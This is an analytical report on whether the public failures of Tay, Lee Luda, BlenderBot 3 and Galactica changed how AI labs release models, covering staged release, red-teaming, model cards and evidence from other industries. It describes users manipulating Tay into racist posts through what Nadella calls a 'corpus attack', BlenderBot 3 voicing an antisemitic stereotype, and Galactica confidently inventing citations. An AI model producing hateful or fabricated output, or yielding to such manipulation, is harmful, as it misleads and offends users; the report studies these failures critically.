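# Did public chatbot failures change how AI labs release models, and how would we know?

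## The failures of 2016 to 2022 and the release practices at issue

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. Most recent ones run on a language model, a system that learns from a large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Between 2016 and 2022, several companies opened such systems to the public and soon ran into trouble: Microsoft with Tay, the Seoul startup ScatterLab with Lee Luda, and Meta twice in the same year, with BlenderBot 3 and Galactica. Today the large AI developers tend to release models in steps, have testers attack them before launch, and publish documents about their limits. According to a popular account, companies adopted these practices because they learned from the earlier failures.

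That account is hard to test because release practice changed after 2016, but so did almost everything else about language models. Models also grew much larger. A 2019 chatbot model mentioned in *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) had 762 million parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training. The paper's own model had 175 billion, about 230 times as many. In the same years, researchers published collections of hostile conversations for testing chatbots, a regulator fined a chatbot maker, and the number of new systems rose sharply. A company that behaved more carefully in 2022 than in 2016 may have been reacting to an earlier public failure or to any of these other changes.

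This report asks whether release practice changed, whether the failures caused the change, and whether it would have happened anyway. Release practice means what a lab observably does when it releases a model: who gets access, in what order, after what tests, and with what documents. Showing that release practice changed doesn't answer the other two questions.

### Four failures

Microsoft put Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Peter Lee, the company's head of research, described it in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) as entertainment for 18- to 24-year-olds in the United States, but anyone on Twitter could write to it. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that, according to Microsoft, Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its replies to each person.

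Hostile users took advantage of this within hours. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, the account first repeated abuse, then generated racially charged messages of its own. Microsoft took it offline within a day. A spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users, and Lee wrote that they had exploited a vulnerability, without saying what it was. It is therefore unclear whether Tay mostly repeated what people told it to repeat, which Microsoft could have fixed by removing one feature, or had learned from the abuse and was producing more, which would call into question the whole idea of learning from strangers. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back on Twitter during a test on 30 March, and it posted about drugs.

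The chatbot Lee Luda (also written Iruda) had the persona of a 20-year-old female student and ran inside Facebook Messenger. A news report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, gives its launch date as 23 December 2020 and counts more than 750,000 users in three weeks. Another report in the database dates the launch to 22 December and describes screenshots of hateful replies about women, sexual minorities, foreigners and people with disabilities. ScatterLab, the developer, suspended the service on Monday 11 January 2021. That Friday, it promised to discard the database and the algorithms, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021).

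People disagreed about where the hateful replies came from. Some press coverage pointed to a personalisation feature that let users train the bot, which would make Luda's failure similar to Tay's. In a post quoted in an AI Incident Database report, Lee Jae-woong, a former chief executive of the ride-sharing company Socar, blamed ScatterLab's biased training data and said the firm should have blocked such messages before launch. ScatterLab must have known about at least part of the problem before the public launch, because its apology, as reported in Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*, mentions hateful expressions that had turned up in the beta test.

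Luda's training data also caused a scandal. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January. It found that ScatterLab had trained Luda's model on about 9.4 billion messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. The messages belonged to about 600,000 users of two other ScatterLab apps, and the firm had not tried to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers or addresses. Those users had agreed to "new service development", but the commission thought this too vague to be valid consent. It also objected that the database supplying Luda's replies contained real KakaoTalk messages without pseudonyms, according to the law firm Shin & Kim's note on the sanction (2021). Verdict reported that the data covered 200,000 children under 14. In April 2021 the commission ordered ScatterLab to pay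 103.3 million won (about $92,900), the first South Korean sanction of its kind against a company using AI, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

Meta released BlenderBot 3 on 5 August 2022 as a research demonstration on a public web page for adults in the United States. It could search the internet and remember the conversation, and users could mark each reply with a thumb up or down. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback in large batches. The model did not change while people talked to it, so a crowd of users could not teach it slurs within hours. Shuster and colleagues anticipated hostile users and named Tay as an example. They also added a safety classifier and a keyword list to check both the user's message and the bot's reply. If either looked unsafe, the bot changed the subject.

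The bot still produced offensive replies. Within three days the journalist Jeff Horwitz had posted a screenshot, which Fortune (2022) described, in which the bot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". Meta's announcement of *BlenderBot 3* had warned about rude or offensive comments, and the company kept the demo online. Joelle Pineau, who directed Meta's fundamental AI research, defended that decision in a note that Meta AI (2022) added to the launch post. She wrote that a quarter of participants had given feedback, on 260,000 messages, and had flagged 0.11 percent as inappropriate. That is just under 300 messages. The figure depends on what users chose to flag, and users who had set out to get an offensive answer, or who agreed with it, had little reason to flag it.

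Three months later, on 15 November, another Meta team released Galactica, a language model for science, with a public web demo. In *Galactica*, Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) hoped the model would organise scientific knowledge better than search engines, "store, combine and reason about" it, and write literature reviews or lecture notes on request. They trained it on a curated collection that included 48 million papers, whereas most developers used whatever text the web provided.

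Meta's Galactica wrote fluent text that was often false. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it and reported on Twitter that in every case the answer was "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Vice found that some of its texts credited real researchers with papers that do not exist. Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022) gives the example of a visitor who got it to write an encyclopedia entry on the benefits of eating crushed glass.

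Galactica's invented references resulted from its design. When a special marker in the text indicated that a citation was due, the model predicted a likely one from the surrounding words instead of looking the paper up. Taylor and colleagues had chosen to see how far a model could get using only its weights, the parameter values learned in training. They knew that a model that stores knowledge this way may blend separate items together, which researchers call hallucination.

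Galactica had some safeguards. Each output came with fine print about unreliable results, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*, and queries such as "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of automated filters. Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, its third day. In 2026 anyone can still download the weights from Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)* page, which includes a caution against using the model in production without safeguards.

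These episodes involved different faults, so a remedy for one can be useless against another. Users manipulated Tay. ScatterLab misused private messages, regardless of how Luda behaved. BlenderBot 3 made offensive statements although no user had retrained it, and Galactica confidently stated falsehoods. One lesson from Tay might be that a public bot must not learn from users while it is running, but BlenderBot 3 followed that rule and still produced a stereotype about Jews. Another might be to filter sensitive subjects more strictly, but Galactica blocked "AIDS" and let fake citations through. A stricter rule on private messages would not have helped Meta with Galactica, which it had trained on open-access scientific text. When a company announces that it has learned from a failure, readers therefore need to find out whether its new practice would have caught that fault.

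### Three practices, and early 2016

Staged release means making a model available in steps, by size, user group or function, with time to observe between steps. It is often combined with gated access, which is open only to users approved through a waitlist, an application or a partnership.

Microsoft staged Tay's release to a limited extent. It first ran user studies with varied groups and, once the team felt comfortable, went straight from those participants to all of Twitter. Lee also pointed to XiaoIce, Microsoft's earlier chatbot in China, which had some 40 million users. XiaoIce could be considered a first stage, but it was a different product in a different language, and Lee himself presented Tay as a test of whether the idea would work elsewhere. Staged release was more developed by 2022, when Meta released BlenderBot 3. Meta let anyone download the versions with 3 billion and 30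 billion parameters but gave the 175-billion version only to researchers who applied, reasoning that the potential for misuse grows with size.

In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can find its faults before or after launch. The record on Tay is ambiguous. Lee wrote that the team had "stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions" and prepared for many types of abuse, which suggests that Microsoft had considered hostile users. But the stated purpose of the stress tests was to make talking to Tay a positive experience, and Lee's account mentions no testers assigned to make it misbehave. Standard materials for red-teaming came later. To train BlenderBot 3's safety classifier, Shuster and colleagues drew on two sets of adversarial examples, from papers published in 2019 and 2020.

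The third practice is published documentation, and the norms, or shared expectations, about what developers should publish. A model card is a short document that comes with a model and states its intended use, test results and limits. A system card is longer, covers a deployed system, and reports its risks, tests and safeguards. Neither was standard in early 2016; the paper that BlenderBot 3's developers cite for model cards appeared in 2019. Microsoft told the public some things about Tay, such as that it had anonymised the public data behind the bot's language, but readers could not get a list of known weaknesses in a format that let them compare Tay with the next company's bot.

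One company's apology for one product is weak evidence for a baseline. Microsoft may have done more testing than Lee described, and other developers may have done more than Microsoft. The absence of the term "red-teaming" proves little by itself, since people can attack their own software for years without calling it that. A safer claim is that in early 2016 outsiders had no routine way to learn who had tested a chatbot, how, or with what result.

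### From fully closed to fully open

Developers usually choose among degrees of release. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options into six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022. The scale is useful here as a historical source because it records how someone close to the subject saw the field just after the four failures. Solaiman worked at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, and was first author of the 2019 paper that BlenderBot 3's developers followed when they released their model by size.

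| Level | What people outside the developer get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or an announcement | Gopher, a language model from DeepMind |
| Gradual or staged | The system in steps, with time for research and monitoring | GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019 |
| Hosted | Use of the model through a simple interface, on the developer's servers | Midjourney, an image generator |
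| Cloud or API | Queries from the user's own software, sometimes further training | GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020 |
| Downloadable | The weights, but not every other component | OPT-175B, the Meta model underneath BlenderBot 3 |
| Fully open | Everything, including training data and code | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

Staged release doesn't quite fit in this list, since it is a way of moving along the scale. Solaiman classified systems by their original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can download it today. Gating applies to several levels, because a developer can restrict access to a hosted model or a downloadable one. Restrictions can also fail. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

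Tay and Luda were hosted systems, so their makers could end access by switching them off. BlenderBot 3 had a hosted demo for American adults, two downloadable models and a gated one. Galactica had a hosted demo and downloadable weights, and Meta withdrew only the demo. Casual visitors lost access, but anyone with the skill and hardware to run the model kept it. That makes more sense if the danger was that ordinary readers would believe the output, which is roughly the reason Pineau gave a year later to VentureBeat (2023). It seems backwards if the danger was a flood of fake papers from people who wanted to make them.

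The scale measures access, not testing. A fully open model may have had much more red-teaming than a closed one, so a move towards closed releases is poor evidence of caution by itself. Solaiman found that releases were mostly open until OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and that closed or limited access then became more common, especially for powerful models from large companies. Luda, BlenderBot 3 and Galactica all came after that shift began, so they cannot have started it. Tay came before it, in 2016, but Solaiman's data begin in 2018 and so cannot show what developers did in the months after Microsoft shut Tay down.

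## How to test whether a company learned from a failure

When people say that a company learned from a failure such as Tay, they may mean that its engineers still talk about it, or that the company would have released its next chatbot differently if the failure had never happened. Evidence for the first claim is easy to find, and writers often offer it as proof of the second.

### Four claims of rising strength

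The weakest claim is that people at the company remember the failure. One dated mention in a paper, talk or interview is enough to establish it. For example, BlenderBot 3's developers named Tay when they wrote about hostile users, so at least some people at Meta remembered Microsoft's failure six years later. This doesn't show that they would have left out the safety classifier if they had never heard of Tay.

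A stronger claim is that the company changed a rule. To check it, an outsider needs the written rule, its date and the previous version, because a company can present an old rule as a new one. The rule's content also matters, because organisations often record the lesson of an incident as one more prohibition, according to *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026). The paper draws on the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who distinguished correcting an action from revising the assumption behind it. Microsoft would only have corrected an action if it had removed the feature that let users dictate Tay's tweets and changed nothing else. It would have revised an assumption by deciding that no public bot should learn from strangers, a rule that would also have covered bots nobody had designed yet.

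Another claim is that behaviour changed, meaning that at later releases the company gave access to different people, ran different tests or published different documents. A new rule is incomplete evidence for this, because organisations don't carry out everything they plan. In *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution*, Pope and Sillito (2026) measured how much planned work was carried out at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, which does most of its engineering in public. They collected 477 reports that engineers had written after incidents between 2015 and 2024, extracted 1,362 planned follow-ups, and looked for the resulting tasks and code changes. For 30 percent of the follow-ups, they found no link to any recorded work. Engineers had completed 72.6 percent of the 810 tasks they could trace, compared with 61.6 percent of a random sample of other tasks. The median task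 took 68 days to close, more than twice as long as ordinary work, and a quarter took 447 days or longer.

Wikimedia is a favourable case, since its engineers chose these follow-ups themselves and anyone can check on them. Even there, the list of planned changes was a poor guide to what the engineers did. Outsiders rarely get even a list from an AI lab. Pope and Sillito also did not examine whether the completed changes prevented later outages.

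The strongest claim is that the company would not have changed its behaviour without the failure. Nobody can observe this directly, so the evidence has to come from timing, from similar companies that had no failure, or from records of how people reached the decision. The claim also has to include a date, because a failure may cause a company to make a change earlier than it otherwise would have. Suppose a lab starts red-teaming in 2017 because its chatbot embarrassed it, and would otherwise have started in 2019, when its competitors did. The failure caused the change in 2017 but made no difference to what the lab was doing in 2020.

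These claims don't always build on one another. Engineers can start to work differently without anyone writing down a rule. New staff can also keep running a test on a checklist without knowing which failure led to it. A company's silence about a failure is therefore weak evidence that the failure had no effect.

### Tests for a single case

This report covers four chatbot failures at three companies, which is too few to compare the companies statistically. Political scientists have the same problem when they ask why a particular war broke out, and many of them use process tracing. They reconstruct the sequence of events and look for evidence that some explanations predict and others don't. In the 1990s, the political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence by how much finding it would strengthen an explanation and how much not finding it would weaken that explanation.

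A hoop test is one that a true claim must pass, so failing it rules a claim out, but passing it only keeps the claim in contention. The simplest hoop test checks timing. In August 2022, with BlenderBot 3, Meta reserved its largest chatbot for approved researchers. It released Galactica three months later, so the Galactica episode can't have taught Meta to do this. The claim that Tay taught Meta to do it passes, because Tay ran in 2016, but so would the same claim about any other event before August 2022.

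A smoking gun is evidence that would be very unlikely unless the claim were true. An example would be an internal message in which a launch manager postpones a chatbot by two weeks so that outside testers can attack it, and gives Tay as the reason. The manager would have little reason to tell colleagues that if Tay had nothing to do with the delay. The same sentence in a press release would be much weaker evidence, since a company has reasons to publish it whether or not it is true. Failing to find such a message barely weakens the claim, because companies seldom release their internal mail.

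Of the other two kinds of test, a straw-in-the-wind test makes an explanation somewhat more or less likely without settling the question. Most of what companies say in public is evidence of this kind. A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others, which a single document almost never does.

The kind of test a clue provides depends on what the investigator already knows. ScatterLab's apology for Luda mentioned hateful expressions that had turned up in the beta test. Suppose the firm had added a filter between the beta test and the public launch. An investigator who didn't know about the beta test might date the failure to the launch and conclude that it could not have caused the filter, when ScatterLab might have been reacting to an earlier appearance of the same fault.

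### How far a piece of evidence should move belief

As Andrew Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, pointed out, these tests draw informally on Bayesian logic, the mathematics of revising a belief in the light of evidence. The rule is short:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a lab changed its release practice after a public failure. Either the failure caused the change or something else did, and we start by giving each explanation a 50 percent probability. The numbers that follow are invented to show how the rule works.

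Suppose an investigator starts with even odds that a failure caused a company to change how it releases models, then finds a vague mention of the failure, such as an executive's remark that the whole field has learned from it. Executives mention famous failures either way, so suppose the chance of such a remark is 0.9 if the failure caused the change and 0.6 if it didn't. The ratio is 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60 percent. If the investigator had instead found a dated launch rule that gives the failure as its reason, the evidence would be stronger. Few companies publish such rules, so suppose the chance of finding one is only 0.3 if the failure caused the change and 0.03 if it didn't. The ratio is 10, which raises the probability from 50 to 91 percent.

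The calculation also works for evidence that an investigator looks for and doesn't find.

| Evidence | Chance if the failure caused the change | Chance if it did not | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague mention of the failure | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| Dated launch rule naming the failure | 0.3 | 0.03 | 91% | 42% |

The mention is a mild hoop test: finding it slightly supports the claim that the company learned from the failure, and not finding it weakens that claim a lot. The launch rule is closer to a smoking gun, since finding it strongly supports the claim but not finding it weakens the claim only a little.

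People will disagree most about how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. Suppose companies like to cite a well-known failure to justify rules they wanted for other reasons, and the probability of seeing the launch rule if the claim is false should be 0.15 instead of 0.03. The rule then raises belief only to 67 percent. The result also depends on the starting belief. With the original 0.03, someone who began at 20 percent, perhaps because so much else changed after 2016, would reach 27 percent after the vague mention and 71 percent after the launch rule.

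An investigator can also easily count the same evidence twice. Ten vague mentions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise the investigator's confidence from 50 to 98 percent if they were independent. If they come from ten executives repeating the same line from the communications department, they count as one mention and should raise it only to 60 percent.

### Rival explanations

An investigator needs to specify what besides the failure could have changed a company's release practice, because they can't judge how likely a document would be under an unspecified explanation. Six rival explanations could account for much of the change, and they predict different things.

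| Rival explanation | How it would change release practice | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models | Developers worry more about misuse as models improve | The strongest models get the tightest access, whether or not the lab has had a failure, and weaker models stay open |
| Commercial competition | Companies protect what they can sell and hurry when a competitor launches | Access narrows while technical documents get thinner, and testing gets shorter after a competitor's launch |
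| Research on bias and toxicity | New datasets and methods make new tests possible | Tests appear soon after the relevant papers, first at labs that employ the researchers, and model cards cite papers instead of failures |
| Security practice | Companies treat models as they already treat other software | Companies with large security teams go first, use security vocabulary, and test products that never failed in the same way |
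| Law | Companies comply with legal duties or prepare for them | Changes cluster around rulings and deadlines, differ between countries, and go little further than the law requires |
| Other scandals | Trouble elsewhere in the company or the industry makes managers cautious | Changes follow the date of that scandal, address its particular fault, and reach products other than chatbots |

If a chatbot failure caused a company to change how it releases models, the change should come soon after the failure, be larger at that company than at its competitors, and address the fault that did the damage. Vicarious learning, in which a company changes its practice because of another organisation's failure, is harder to detect because it removes the difference between companies. If every lab learned as much from Tay as Microsoft did, comparing Microsoft with its competitors would show no difference.

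Sometimes two explanations predict the same response. ScatterLab promised to discard Luda's database in the same week that it suspended the bot and the data regulator opened its investigation, so the timing can't show whether the company was responding to the public failure or to the law. Meta's decision to restrict access to the largest BlenderBot 3 model is easier to explain. The developers cited its greater potential for misuse, which almost exactly matches the explanation that labs restrict models because they are more capable. Tay could also have prompted the decision, but the developers' stated reason doesn't depend on it.

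More than one explanation can also be true. A manager may have wanted outside testers for years and got the budget only after a scandal, so evidence that the company was following security practice isn't evidence that the failure had no effect. Some of the other explanations also depend on the failures. If Tay prompted a researcher to collect hostile conversations, and the collection later became a standard test, then Tay changed practice through that research. Research is a competing explanation only if somebody would have done it anyway.

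### Learning from failure in other industries

The popular account is appealing partly because other industries seem to have learned from their disasters. Researchers who study those industries have far more cases to work with, but they usually measure learning by whether later failures became rarer, rather than by whether companies changed their practices. A lab could test its models more carefully and still have more failures because it releases more models to more people.

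Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, studied organisations that launch rockets into orbit. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. They found that organisations that had failed before were less likely to fail than those that had not. They also estimated that, after a year, organisations kept 89 percent of what they had gained from a failure but only 34 percent of what they had gained from a success. They inferred these percentages from a parameter in a statistical model and did not test what engineers remembered.

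The same fault drew very different responses after two space shuttle flights. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch but completed its mission, and NASA did little about it. In early 2003 the same fault destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. A commission then went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes. If AI companies respond in the same way, a bad chatbot answer that no journalist notices will lead to much less change than an equally bad one that makes the news. Madsen and Desai allowed that organizations might learn from success in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

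Other evidence on rockets is less encouraging. Goddard and Hart (2024), in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures*, found that more than 5 percent of orbital launches fail, with no significant improvement in fifty years. Both results can hold if experienced organisations improve while newcomers keep failing. The Space Review put new rocket companies' chance of failure at 57 percent on their second flight and 33 percent on their third, and attributed much of the drop to companies that failed and never flew again. Similarly, if companies that withdraw a chatbot leave the business, those that remain will look like good learners even if none of them learned anything.

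Aviation has better data. In *Learning from Complexity*, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) followed 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. A federal agency had reported on each of the airlines' 1,346 accidents and incidents, and two coders sorted the causes into 23 categories. Haunschild and Sullivan tested whether an airline's record over the previous three years predicted its rate of accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, allowing for its size, age and profits. Each earlier accident or incident, with recent ones weighted more heavily, was associated with a rate 0.041 lower, or about 1 percent of the average rate of 4.07.

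Variety in the causes made a bigger difference. When the causes of an airline's recent events were more varied by one standard deviation, a typical difference within the sample, the expected rate fell by 1.66, about two fifths of the average. Haunschild and Sullivan thought that varied causes lead people to look beyond blaming the pilot. An airline executive told them about one pilot who took off without de-icing the plane and a maintenance crew who, on another flight, forgot to replace covers on the engines. The airline found nothing in common between the accidents until it looked at its own culture, which rewarded on-time departures.

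The airline results also suggest that learning from failure is not straightforward. Experience with a particular cause did not reduce later events with that cause, except in accidents with only one cause. The largest carriers did not benefit from variety in their own record and seemed to learn from the industry's experience instead. This matters when applying the result to companies as large as Microsoft or Meta.

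*Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examines whether companies learn from each other's accidents. It studies accident costs at the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001 and compares each railroad's accident rate with its aspiration level, roughly the rate it regarded as normal. Railroads benefited more from their own accidents when their rate was near that level, and more from other railroads' accidents when it was well above or below. By analogy, a lab whose record has just become unusually bad would be the most likely to study its competitors' failures. But the sample covers a few large firms that ran similar trains for decades, and because the study measures costs, it can't distinguish fewer accidents from less costly ones.

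A more basic problem with this research is that its usual method, which predicts the next failure from the running totals of past successes and past failures, can find learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, generated random datasets in which every attempt had the same 1 percent chance of failing, so no learning could occur. When they applied the method, it detected statistically significant learning in more than 99 percent of the datasets.

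Between one failure and the next, the total number of failures stays the same while the total number of successes rises. Each stretch ends with a failure by definition, so the failure always comes when the success count is at its highest within that stretch. As a result, the method makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure and, to compensate, makes failures appear to lower it. A second fault makes such accidental patterns appear significant far too often.

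Bennett and Snyder also tried the usual method on American liver transplants. The method again indicated learning, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data made to resemble the transplants. They then used a sounder test on about 111,000 operations and found that a patient's death within a day didn't improve the odds for the next patient at the same centre. If anything, the next patient's risk was slightly higher.

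They listed the rocket, airline and railroad studies among those with similar methods but did not rerun them, and advised readers to treat the results with caution rather than reject them. The airline study may be less affected, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted events over three years instead of keeping a running total from the beginning, and their main result concerns the variety of causes. The rocket study needs more caution because it used running totals of both successes and failures, and its finding that failure teaches more than success is the result this method tends to produce when nobody has learned anything.

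Car recalls also offer evidence on whether outside pressure helps companies learn. *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) compared carmakers' voluntary recalls with those forced by the authorities, and found that voluntary recalls did more to reduce later forced ones. But a recall depends on a decision as well as a defect, so a carmaker can lower its count by building better cars or by recalling fewer defective ones.

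Publicity seems to influence that decision. *The effects of the news media on a firm's voluntary product recalls* covers 22 car manufacturers in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. More news about the safety of a manufacturer's cars led to more voluntary recalls, and negative coverage strengthened the effect. Coverage had no effect on forced recalls, and among voluntary ones it affected only those for severe defects. This is the closest parallel to a chatbot scandal, because it links press coverage to a decision that managers were free to make. But a recall corresponds to taking Galactica's demo offline, and it doesn't show whether the company designs and tests its next product differently.

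### What those industries had and AI lacks

Comparing failures fairly requires a rate, the number of failures divided by the number of flights, releases or messages. In the airline study, the 12 largest airlines had 531 accidents and incidents, while 174 medium-sized regional airlines had 371. Per 100,000 departures, however, the large airlines had 1.18 and the regional ones 8.78, so ranking by the number of events alone would put the two groups in the wrong order. Meta published the number of messages for BlenderBot 3, which was 260,000. One such figure isn't enough to identify a trend, and a comparison with Galactica or Tay would need similar figures for them.

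Failures in these industries were also hard to hide or dispute. A rocket that misses its orbit has clearly failed, and American airlines must report their accidents. But a chatbot can insult a user without anyone else learning of it, and people disagree about which answers count as failures. Databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news reports, so they are likely to miss failures that journalists didn't notice.

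Outside investigators may matter most. *My Accident or Yours?*, by Dahlin and Baum, returns to the freight railroads and distinguishes four ways an organisation can learn from an accident. It can analyse its own accidents, copy what others did after theirs, adopt an outside agency's recommendations from the investigation of a particular accident, or follow regulations the agency based on the pattern of many accidents. Its title stresses the importance of such third parties for learning from others. Among the four chatbot failures, only Luda led to a published investigation by a public authority, and the South Korean commission examined how ScatterLab had handled personal data, not why the bot produced hateful replies. A company that wanted to learn from Tay could draw on Microsoft's own short account and press coverage.

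Recent work on AI incidents has found the same gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) says incident analysis in AI safety is still at an early stage and warns that collecting reports does not by itself enable anyone to learn from them. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examines the 962 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in March 2025. The database's founders modelled it on aviation incident reporting, but it has no investigators of its own, and critics complain that news reports contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid the same mistake.

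Richards and colleagues also read the reports that the database's editors had marked as responses. Only five, including Microsoft's post about Tay, were official statements in which a developer or deployer voluntarily acknowledged the incident. In all five, the company said it intended to learn, but by the researchers' reading, none explained what it was learning or what it would do differently. Without those details, an outsider could not establish from the statements that even a rule had changed.

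## What companies said they had learned

People at Microsoft and Meta also talked about the failures outside official statements, in speeches, interviews and tweets, and some of their remarks were fairly specific.

A company's statement about what it learned is stronger evidence if it names a specific change, such as an application form, that an outsider could look for. It is also stronger if it came before the change, because a promise can turn out to be false, whereas someone explaining an existing practice can pick whichever past event makes the best story. Finally, it is stronger if making it could hurt the speaker, for example by admitting that a team skipped its checks rather than calling a scandal a valuable lesson. A company that had changed nothing could easily make a statement that meets none of these criteria.

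### Microsoft after Tay

Microsoft published Peter Lee's post on 25 March 2016, two days after Tay's launch. Lee admitted a "critical oversight" and took responsibility for not foreseeing the attack. He wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent. But he also argued that nobody can predict every misuse, so developers have to improve their systems with many people, "often in public forums", while taking great care at each step. A company could follow that advice and still launch its next chatbot as publicly as Tay.

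Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke about Tay five days later, in a keynote he gave with Terry Myerson at the company's annual developer conference (Nadella and Myerson, 2016, *Satya Nadella and Terry Myerson*). He gave it only a few sentences. He had just set out principles for AI, including that it should bring out the best of humanity, and said Tay was "not up to this mark". He said Microsoft would start over in the United States, keep running XiaoIce in China and a similar bot in Japan, and try to find out why they behaved differently. He also said the principles were already guiding other products, which suggests that Microsoft had them before Tay failed. Later in the keynote, Microsoft announced tools to help every developer build bots.

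Nadella was more specific in September, when Quartz asked him about attacks on AI. He said one of his biggest lessons from Tay was that AI has to withstand them. Companies already designed software to survive floods of malicious traffic, and he thought they should also prepare for a "corpus attack", in which people pollute the text that a system learns from. He asked whether a company should launch on a public corpus or "in a different corpus first and watch". He seems to have meant trying a bot in another setting before opening it to everyone, which would be a form of staged release.

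However, Nadella raised this as a question, among techniques Microsoft was still learning, and named no product that would get such a trial. He had also said that Microsoft saw no comparable attack in China. XiaoIce, its chatbot there, had in effect been a trial on a different corpus, and it had not exposed the weakness that Twitter users found. Testing with a different audience first helps only if that audience is as hostile as the next one. Nadella also gave outsiders no way to measure progress. When Quartz asked what Microsoft had concretely done about its principles, he said he didn't want to think of them as a scorecard.

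A year later Nadella was vaguer. At the London launch of his book *Hit Refresh*, he said that Tay had "really influenced our design principles", Shepherd reports in *Tay scandal taught us to take accountability, says Microsoft CEO*. He said Microsoft had to foresee attacks and work out how to test that an AI system would not lose control. The remarks Shepherd quoted mention neither polluted training data nor a trial launch.

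### Meta in 2022

In a note dated 8 August 2022, Joelle Pineau defended the BlenderBot 3 demo. She called the offensive replies painful to see but argued that developers need such demos to build robust chatbots, and she reported that Meta had already collected 70,000 conversations. Shuster and colleagues had made the same argument in the launch post three days earlier, writing that researchers can't simulate every conversation in a laboratory and that the demo was itself part of the research. Pineau was therefore restating a belief that Meta had held before anyone complained. Lee had drawn a similar conclusion from Tay.

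Unlike Lee, Pineau put some of the responsibility on users, who had to accept that the bot might make untrue or offensive statements and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. She also reported that users had flagged 1.36 percent of messages as nonsensical, about twelve times the share they flagged as inappropriate, though the nonsense had attracted less attention. Her note announced no change in response to either problem.

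When Meta withdrew Galactica's demo that November, the project behind it, Papers with Code, thanked the community for its feedback and said it had "paused the demo for now", according to Vice. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, tweeted, "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported that he also defended Galactica as a demo rather than a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant in a car. LeCun blamed the critics and named nothing that Meta should have done differently. His tweets were less polished than a corporate apology, and they suggest that at least one senior person at Meta saw the withdrawal as a concession to public pressure.

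### Accounts from 2023

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, discussed Tay on the podcast *Hard Fork* on 10 February 2023, three days after Microsoft announced a new version of Bing with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) quotes him as saying that Microsoft had concluded from Tay that it needed to get serious about safety and ethics, not that it should never do this again. He called Tay "one of the catalyzing events". Scott added that because Microsoft had since worked on its principles, there was less internal resistance when OpenAI's new model arrived. In his account, learning from Tay helped Microsoft launch sooner. About a week after the podcast, Mollman (2023) reported that the new chatbot had left a *New York Times* columnist "deeply unsettled".

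Later that month, Meta released the language model Llama to researchers who filled out a form. When asked why the form was needed, LeCun said that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, with Galactica, "people threw vitriol at our face", VentureBeat reported. This is the most direct attribution of a release restriction to a public failure that anyone at either company made, because LeCun gave one failure as the reason for a specific restriction while it was still new.

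Even so, Meta had already used gated access for BlenderBot 3, so the Galactica episode explains at most why Meta returned to gated access after letting anyone download Galactica. LeCun also attributed the access form to the criticism without conceding that the critics were right. A company that restricts a model only to avoid abuse from critics has little reason to continue once they lose interest. LeCun also had an interest in giving this explanation, since it blamed the critics for a form that researchers found inconvenient.

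In August 2023, Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI engineering at Microsoft, called Tay "a very important learning experience in the company". She said nothing else about Tay in CTech's *Bird's eye view*. The claim that Microsoft set up her department because of Tay is the reporter's, although it appears in the same sentence as her quotation.

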